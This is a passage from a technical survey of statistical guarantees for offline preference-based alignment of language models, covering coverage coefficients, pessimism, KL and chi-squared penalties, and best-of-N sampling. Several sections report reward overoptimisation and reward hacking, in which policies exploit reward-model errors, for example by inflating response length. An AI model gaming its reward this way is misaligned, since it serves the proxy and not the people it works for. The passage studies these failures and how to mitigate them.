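Two papers from 2026 obtain a faster rate by solving the estimated game as it stands. *Beyond Pessimism* keeps the two-player setting. Its coverage condition takes the average of D² when one side plays the equilibrium policy and the other plays any policy at all, and requires this average to be at most some C_uni. Here D² compares candidate payoff functions on pairs of responses. For N candidates, the penalised duality gap is then at most of order

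(1/β + 1/β³) · C_uni log(N/δ)/n.

The proof first bounds the distance between the learned equilibrium and the true one. The KL penalty makes the game strongly curved, so β/2 times the squared distance is at most a term that is linear in the payoff errors. One part of this term contains the errors when a single side departs from the true equilibrium, and the other contains the errors when both sides depart. The second part cancels because an error in one side's favour counts equally against the other.

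Only the first part is left, so the learned policy itself needs no coverage. The distance is at most 2/β times the largest error of that kind. The gap grows with the squares of the distance and the error, and squared errors shrink like 1/n, so the gap also shrinks like 1/n.

The dependence on β is polynomial. Reducing β from 1 to 0.1 raises the factor from 2 to 1,010, whereas exp(1/β) would rise from 2.7 to 22,000. The paper also replaces the exact solution with T rounds of self-play, which add an error of order 1/(β√T).

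*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* allows m players, each with a separate reward between 0 and 1, so that one player's gain need not be another's loss. Its target is the total amount that players could gain on their own penalised objectives by deviating one at a time. Its coverage condition replaces the unknown equilibrium with π_ref. The data must cover every situation in which one player does anything at all and the others follow their reference policies, with a largest ratio of C_uni. A developer can in principle check this before learning anything, because the reference policies are known. The bound is of order

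m · exp(m/β) · C_uni log(N/δ)/(βn).

The exponential factor comes from moving from the reference policies to the learned ones. The proof applies the KL cap of exp(1/β) once for each opponent, so it would support m − 1 instead of m in the exponent. For two players at β = 0.1, this would reduce the factor from about 485 million to 22,000.

The fast rate here depends on the players randomising independently. When they do, an error in the rewards changes a player's estimated value and the estimated value of that player's best reply by the same amount, so the first-order errors cancel. The paper's more practical algorithm finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal, so the errors no longer cancel and the rate is 1/√n.

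### How these results fit with the impossibility theorem

Both 2026 theorems assume coverage of the replies, so neither contradicts the impossibility result. In the example with A, B and C, the data contain no comparisons involving C, so both coefficients are infinite. The fast rates show that pessimism is unnecessary once the replies are covered, but not that covering the winner is enough.

The assumption is hard to satisfy for language models. If both responses in each pair come from π_ref, the condition defined relative to π_ref amounts to all-policy coverage with no restriction on the policy class. The condition based on D² can be much weaker when responses share features.

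The target also differs, because Huang and colleagues measure the gap without a penalty, whereas the 2026 papers penalise opponents for giving replies that are rare under π_ref. Suppose π_ref gives C once in a million times instead of never, and the learned policy gives A and B about equally often. With 10,000 comparisons, C is still missing from the data 98% of the time. If C always beats B, the best opposing policy gains 0.25 without a penalty. With the penalty, the largest gain is about 0.11 at β = 0.01 and only about 0.000001 at β = 0.1.

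For a fixed β, a weak guarantee therefore holds with no assumption about replies, provided that π_ref generated the data. Margins lie between −1 and 1, so neither the learned policy nor a best reply to it can exceed exp(2/β) times the reference probability of any response. If s is now the typical error of a fitted margin on pairs from π_ref, applying Cauchy–Schwarz to both sides bounds the penalised duality gap by

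2 exp(2/β) · s.

At s = 0.01, this is 0.15 for β = 1, but nearly 10 million for β = 0.1.

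## What the bounds say about language models

For language models, the coverage coefficients in these guarantees are very large. By Jensen's inequality, C^π is at least exp(KL), so a policy with a KL divergence of 10 from π_ref has a C^π of at least 22,000. For a target of ε = 0.1 on the plain objective, C^π/ε² alone is at least 2.2 million comparisons.

The other factors raise the number much further. The last column of the table uses FREEHAND's single-policy guarantee, assuming 100 candidate reward functions with values between 0 and 1, and a 1% failure probability.

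| KL divergence | Smallest possible C^π | C^π/ε² at ε = 0.1 | Comparisons the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 270 | 190,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 15,000 | 11 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.2 million | 1.6 billion |
| 27 | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^16 |

The dialogue dataset in the original DPO experiments has 170,000 pairs, which is enough for a divergence of about 0.9. Using linear rewards in 1,000 features instead of the 100 candidates would multiply the numbers in the last column by about 750. Increasing the reward range from 1 to 5, which corresponds to more consistent judges, would multiply them by nearly 900 at the same ε.

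Trained models move much further from π_ref than this and can still work. In experiments by Song and colleagues, a summarisation model trained with HyPO had a divergence of 49 and a win rate of 50.5%. For such a model, the upper bound on the shortfall is too large to be useful, but the actual shortfall may still be small.

### Why a huge ratio need not mean a huge error

The bound √(C^π · s²) is attained only when the reward error is concentrated on the responses whose probability rose most. A language model can reach a huge probability ratio without this concentration, because small changes to each token's probability multiply over a long response.

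Suppose a response consists of 100 choices between two words, which π_ref makes at random, and the reward is a weighted sum of the choices. A policy that picks the better word 72% of the time has a KL divergence of 10. Its average ratio for each choice is 1.1936, and these ratios multiply, so C^π is 1.1936^100, or about 48 million. The feature-covariance measure is a sum instead, and each choice adds 0.1936 for the policy's average features, for a total of about 19. With s² = 0.0001, C^π gives a bound of 70 on the policy's average reward error. The feature-covariance bound uses s²/2, because s² is the squared error in the reward difference between two responses, so it is √(19 × 0.00005), or about 0.03.

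The example relies on a reward that is a sum over choices. Without such structure, the worst case can occur. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that are given a fitted reward and told only its average squared error under π_ref. For any such method and each value of C^π from 16 up to the largest possible, it constructs a problem on which the method falls short of a comparison policy by at least a quarter of √(C^π · s²), where s² is now the squared error of the reward itself. At C^π = 22,000, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.1 would require a typical reward error below 0.0027.

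The tabular lower bound of Ji and colleagues also applies when judgements on one response give no information about another. With S = 1,000 prompts, A = 100 responses per prompt, a largest ratio of C = 22,000 and a weak penalty, SAC/ε² is 220 billion data points at ε = 0.1. The amount of data a language model needs therefore depends mainly on how well its reward model generalises between responses. None of these coefficients measures that for a neural network.

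### Checking the assumptions

Realisability is the assumption that the true reward is among the candidates. Without it, more comparisons can't reduce s² to zero, so the guarantee stops improving at √(C^π · s²). If the typical error s stays at 0.05, this limit is 0.1 for C^π = 4 and 7.4 for C^π = 22,000, which is too large to be useful. Huang and Block's group proved a lower bound showing that, in general, no method can remove this limit by making better use of the same fitted reward.

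DPO makes the same assumption about its policy class, but the assumption seems to fit less well there. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward to label dialogue pairs according to the Bradley–Terry model. They then trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the same checkpoint, with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The explicit model's preference probabilities were closer to the true ones than the DPO policy's, and it was more accurate on newly generated responses.

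Both methods would have found the same label probabilities if the two classes had matched and training had been exact. The result is consistent with Shi and colleagues' argument that a simple reward can require a complicated policy, although imperfect training could also explain it. The simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the test does not capture the additional misfit from pooling the labels of people who disagree.

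A second assumption is that π_ref generated the responses. Barla and colleagues note that χPO's guarantee requires this exactly, while RPO's needs a baseline policy whose ratio to the data distribution is bounded. If another model generated the data, the relevant coverage coefficient can be as large as C^π times the largest ratio of π_ref to that model. If π_ref is 5% more likely than the other model to produce each token of a 100-token response, the ratio for that response is 1.05^100, or about 130, so the guarantee could require 130 times as many comparisons. Ahmed, Wang and Wang write that practical datasets are often sparse and uneven, which makes poorly covered responses more likely.

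Independence fails in more ordinary ways. A dataset may contain many pairs for each prompt, and then the number of prompts limits how well the reward generalises to new prompts. The same rater may also label many pairs. If each rater labels 100 pairs and the errors in any two of those labels have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of an average label is about six times as large as it would be with independent errors. For that average, 170,000 labels give about the same precision as 29,000 independent ones. A bias that all raters share doesn't average out, so it leaves a permanent error, like the corruption that Weng and colleagues analyse.

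The proofs also assume that the learner finds the exact optimum. If training instead stops at a policy whose score is ξ below the best possible score, the three-bracket argument still holds, but the bound on the shortfall grows by ξ. Nobody can compute the best possible score for a language model, so ξ is unknown. A larger ξ is not always harmful, because stopping early can give a better policy than full optimisation when the fitted reward is misleading.

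On the plain objective, the best penalty weight β often depends on quantities that developers don't know, so they try several values and compare the results. If they train ten policies and collect 1,000 fresh judgements of each, then by Hoeffding's inequality all ten measured win rates are within 5.5 percentage points of the true ones with 95% probability. This solves much of the problem, but it uses new judgements, which the offline setting rules out. Using an AI judge avoids the cost of human judgements but introduces the AI judge's errors.

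### Overoptimisation in experiments

The standard way to measure overoptimisation is to replace human labellers with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the comparisons, a smaller proxy model learns from them, and the experimenter tracks the gold reward while a policy optimises the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design and found that the gold reward first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then falls.

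In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall for DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. Their model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than the one with 1 billion. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues got higher gold scores with larger proxy models, but that policy size made little difference across the two sizes they tried.

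*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) repeated the exercise with language models as judges. The gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had more votes, and was right on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled story pairs to train smaller judges, some of which gave only a verdict while others wrote out their reasoning first. Each small judge then compared new pairs of stories from a policy, and the policy was trained on those verdicts with the DPO loss. The gold judge gave no new labels for training, so the information about its preferences was fixed, as in two-stage alignment.

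When the reasoning judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points (a scale fitted to pairwise results) and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the peak version to the later one about 85% of the time. Training the judge helped at first, but by the end of the run the policy was rated slightly lower than one trained with an untrained reasoning judge, which was at 542 at the same step.

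The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out stories at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. This is consistent with the error bounds, because a low average error on one distribution doesn't determine the error on a policy that moves away from it. The held-out stories were also written by people rather than sampled from π_ref.

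The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse. The gold judge is another limitation because it is a learned model that gives verdicts without reasoning, like the judges that performed better. Its agreement with votes on human stories also may not hold for stories from an optimised policy. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive overall.

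These experiments varied model size and training time more than the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement M comparisons can support at all. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. There are two limits on the average gain over π_ref:

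- A policy with KL divergence K can gain at most σ√(2K), even if it knows every reward.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. An unjudged response is worth only the average, so the learner can do no better than the best of those 2pM, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above average.

The gain is therefore at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within about a factor of √2 of this limit when K and M are large. The dataset compares every pair among √(2M) responses, and the learner picks the response that wins most often.

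Making full use of a divergence K takes about exp(K)/(2p) comparisons, so the exponential from Jensen's inequality appears here too. At K = 10 and p = 1%, that is about 1.1 million comparisons. Raising K much beyond log(pM) gives the policy more room to exploit errors but no more information.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. A gain proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Under that law, increasing M from 1,000 to 300,000 raises the gain by only 35%.

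The fit does not establish that real responses share as little information as independent draws do. The law fit better than linear and square-root growth in every setting, but both of those rise much faster, and many other curves that flatten out would also fit better than they do. The comparisons also came from only 1,000 prompts, so returns might diminish because new pairs on old prompts add little.

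### Uncertainty estimates for neural reward models

The most common substitute for a confidence width in a neural reward model is an ensemble. The developer trains several reward models that differ in their random starting points or data, then scores each response by their lowest reward, or by their average reward minus a multiple of the spread.

In the earlier example with 100 rare responses, a learner with one reward model almost certainly prefers an overrated rare response to a better common one. Using the lowest score from five models with independent errors reduces the chance of that mistake to about 1%.

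But if the five models share half of their error variance, the chance rises to about 78%. Taking the lowest score protects only against errors that differ between models, so the search over 100 responses still finds the ones that all five overrate.

Coste and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles help to mitigate overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members share errors. Models trained on the same comparisons can all make the same error, such as scoring answers higher because they are longer.

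Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) use an adversary instead in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*. They work with general preferences, where pessimism can have the odd side effect of making the learner give a response that the data never compares with the others. If response A always beats B in the data, and neither has been compared with C, a pessimistic learner must allow for an opponent that plays C and beats A every time. Against that opponent, only C avoids losing, because it ties. But A might equally beat C every time, so always giving C is no safer than always giving A. The learner's best worst case is to give A and C half the time each.

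Their remedy is to let the opponent play only policies that the data cover. With coverage level C and with ε bounding how far the plausible preference models disagree on the data, the resulting policy beats any covered policy with probability at least

1/2 − 2√(Cε).

For C = 4 and ε = 0.001, this is 37%. The guarantee doesn't conflict with the earlier impossibility theorem for general preferences, because it applies only to opponents that the data cover.

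The practical algorithm, P3O, trains the policy and a preference model together. The preference model changes so as to make the policy's current responses look worse, while a penalty keeps its predictions on the data close to the maximum-likelihood fit. PRPO is the same method with a reward model. Gupta and colleagues compared both with three methods that lack pessimism, DPO, REINFORCE (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) and Nash-EMA (self-play against a preference model). The summarisation policy had 770 million parameters and the policy for a helpful assistant had 8 billion. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the best checkpoint of each method:

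| Win rate | Against DPO | Against REINFORCE | Against Nash-EMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O, summaries | 65% | 63% | 66% |
| PRPO, summaries | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| P3O, assistant | 69% | 54% | 33% |
| PRPO, assistant | 62% | 46% | 24% |

The summarisation results clearly favour pessimism. On the assistant task, Nash-EMA won easily. Its responses were about 40–50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO, and more than half were formatted as lists. When Gupta and colleagues asked the judge to value concision as well as helpfulness, P3O and PRPO did much better. The ranking on this task therefore depends on whether a reader considers length a fault, and the original judge did not.

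In the summarisation task, REINFORCE inflated the length of its summaries but stayed closer to π_ref in KL divergence than P3O and PRPO did. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on a pessimistic reward model, without any KL penalty, could diverge far from π_ref and still perform well. Both results suggest that distance from π_ref is a poor measure of how much a policy has exploited its reward model.

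The experiments don't test the theorem directly. To make P3O practical, Gupta and colleagues replace the objective in the guarantee with an upper bound on it, and a policy that maximises the upper bound may not do well on the original. In the language-model experiments, they also set the opponent-restricting parameter to zero because π_ref and the data distribution were similar.

### Choosing among sampled responses

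A developer can also apply pessimism without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N responses from π_ref and returns the one with the highest fitted reward. A larger N gives the system more good responses to choose from but also adds rarer responses on which the reward model may be wrong.

Suppose half of the responses to a prompt are good, with a reward of 0.8, and the rest are poor, with a reward of 0. The reward model scores every response correctly except for one poor response in 10,000, which it scores at 1. The model's average squared error is then only 0.0001.

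| N | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the N draws, so it gives no response more than N times as often as π_ref does. Its C^π is therefore at most N, and its average reward error is at most √(N · s²). Huang and colleagues combine this with the chance of missing a good response. Up to constants, the shortfall from a comparison policy π on the plain objective is at most

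R · C^π · log(R/s)/N + √(N · s²).

For C^π = 4, R = 1 and s = 0.01, the sum is smallest at N ≈ 240, where it is about 0.23. With the best choice of N, the bound shrinks as s^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general. A reward fitted to n comparisons has s of order 1/√n, so the bound shrinks as n^(−1/3), slower than the usual n^(−1/2). Best-of-N reaches the n^(−1/2) rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when the *largest* ratio of the comparison policy is small.

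Their alternative samples from the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty. It weights each response a by that policy's ratio to π_ref, which is max{0, (r̂(a) − λ)/β}. The algorithm first draws N responses and finds the λ at which their average weight is 1. It then draws again, accepts each response with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

In the example at β = 0.1, λ is about 0.6. Good responses have a weight of 2, the overrated response 4, and the other poor responses 0. The system accepts a good response half the time it draws one and the overrated response every time, so it needs about four draws on average. It returns the overrated response only 0.04% of the time, and drawing more responses doesn't raise this rate. The average true reward stays at 0.80.

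The sampler has χPO's guarantee without the training, provided N is at least about R/β, ignoring logarithmic factors. With the best β, the shortfall is at most of order √(C^π · s²), which matches the lower bound of Huang and colleagues. In the numerical example above, again ignoring constants, the full bound is 0.06, compared with 0.23 for best-of-N. Sampling from the KL-penalised policy in the same way could take exp(R/β) draws, or about 22,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.1.

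As in training, the best β depends on quantities that the developer may not know. The theorem also uses the reward error for each individual prompt, but fitting a reward to comparisons controls only the average error over prompts. A single β can therefore be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic sampler on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and up to 8,192 draws. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to π_ref, while the sampler raised it by 0.9%, about the size of the margin of error. With the two largest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%, with best-of-N slightly ahead. These figures use the best β for each case, which favours the sampler. The theory predicts a small gap on such tasks because, when answers are either right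 or wrong, the average and largest ratios are the same for a policy that samples from the correct answers in proportion to π_ref.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this sampler too conservative because it restrains all unusual responses alike, including good ones. They return to subtracting an uncertainty estimate from each response's reward. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the network predicts a response's features poorly, they treat the response as unfamiliar and lower its score. They trained the network only on GSM8K and tested it on unfamiliar material from BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks.

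| Accuracy when selecting by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus uncertainty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Low uncertainty only | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The uncertainty penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But in the last row, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response did better than the reward model's best result on both tasks, and better than the combination on BigBench-Hard. Familiar responses may simply be more likely to be correct. The penalty would then help by adding a second, better signal of quality, whether or not it measures the reward model's error. Yu and colleagues' proof that the penalty improves on best-of-N covers only a simplified linear setting with strong conditions.

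All of these methods start from a reward model that has already been fitted. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) includes the fitting in the problem. In its setting, every response is either acceptable or not, and π_ref gives an acceptable one with probability at least γ on essentially every prompt. The learner sees m prompts with k responses each, and error-free labels showing which responses are acceptable. For a new prompt, it must pick an acceptable response from k fresh draws.

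An acceptable response is among the draws with probability at least 1 − ε if

k ≥ (1/γ) log(1/ε).

With ε = 1%, 47 draws are enough when γ = 10%, but 4.6 million are needed when γ is one in a million. The factor 1/γ is again a coverage coefficient, since it bounds the ratio π/π_ref for a policy π that samples only acceptable responses.

The reward class determines whether any finite m is enough. Hanneke and colleagues define the alignment dimension as the largest d for which there is a list of d items, each a prompt with two responses, that meets the following condition. For every way of choosing one response from each item, some reward in the class accepts all the chosen responses and rejects all the others. Labels on some items in such a list therefore don't determine the labels on the rest. They prove that learning is possible exactly when the alignment dimension is finite. The learner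 fits a rule for comparing two responses and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

With 100 prompts and 10 responses per prompt, a table with a separate label for every response has dimension 500, because each prompt supplies five separate pairs. With infinitely many prompts, the dimension is infinite and no amount of data is enough. The theorem assumes error-free labels and a class that contains the true reward, so its condition is a minimum requirement for language models, not an estimate of how many judgements they need.
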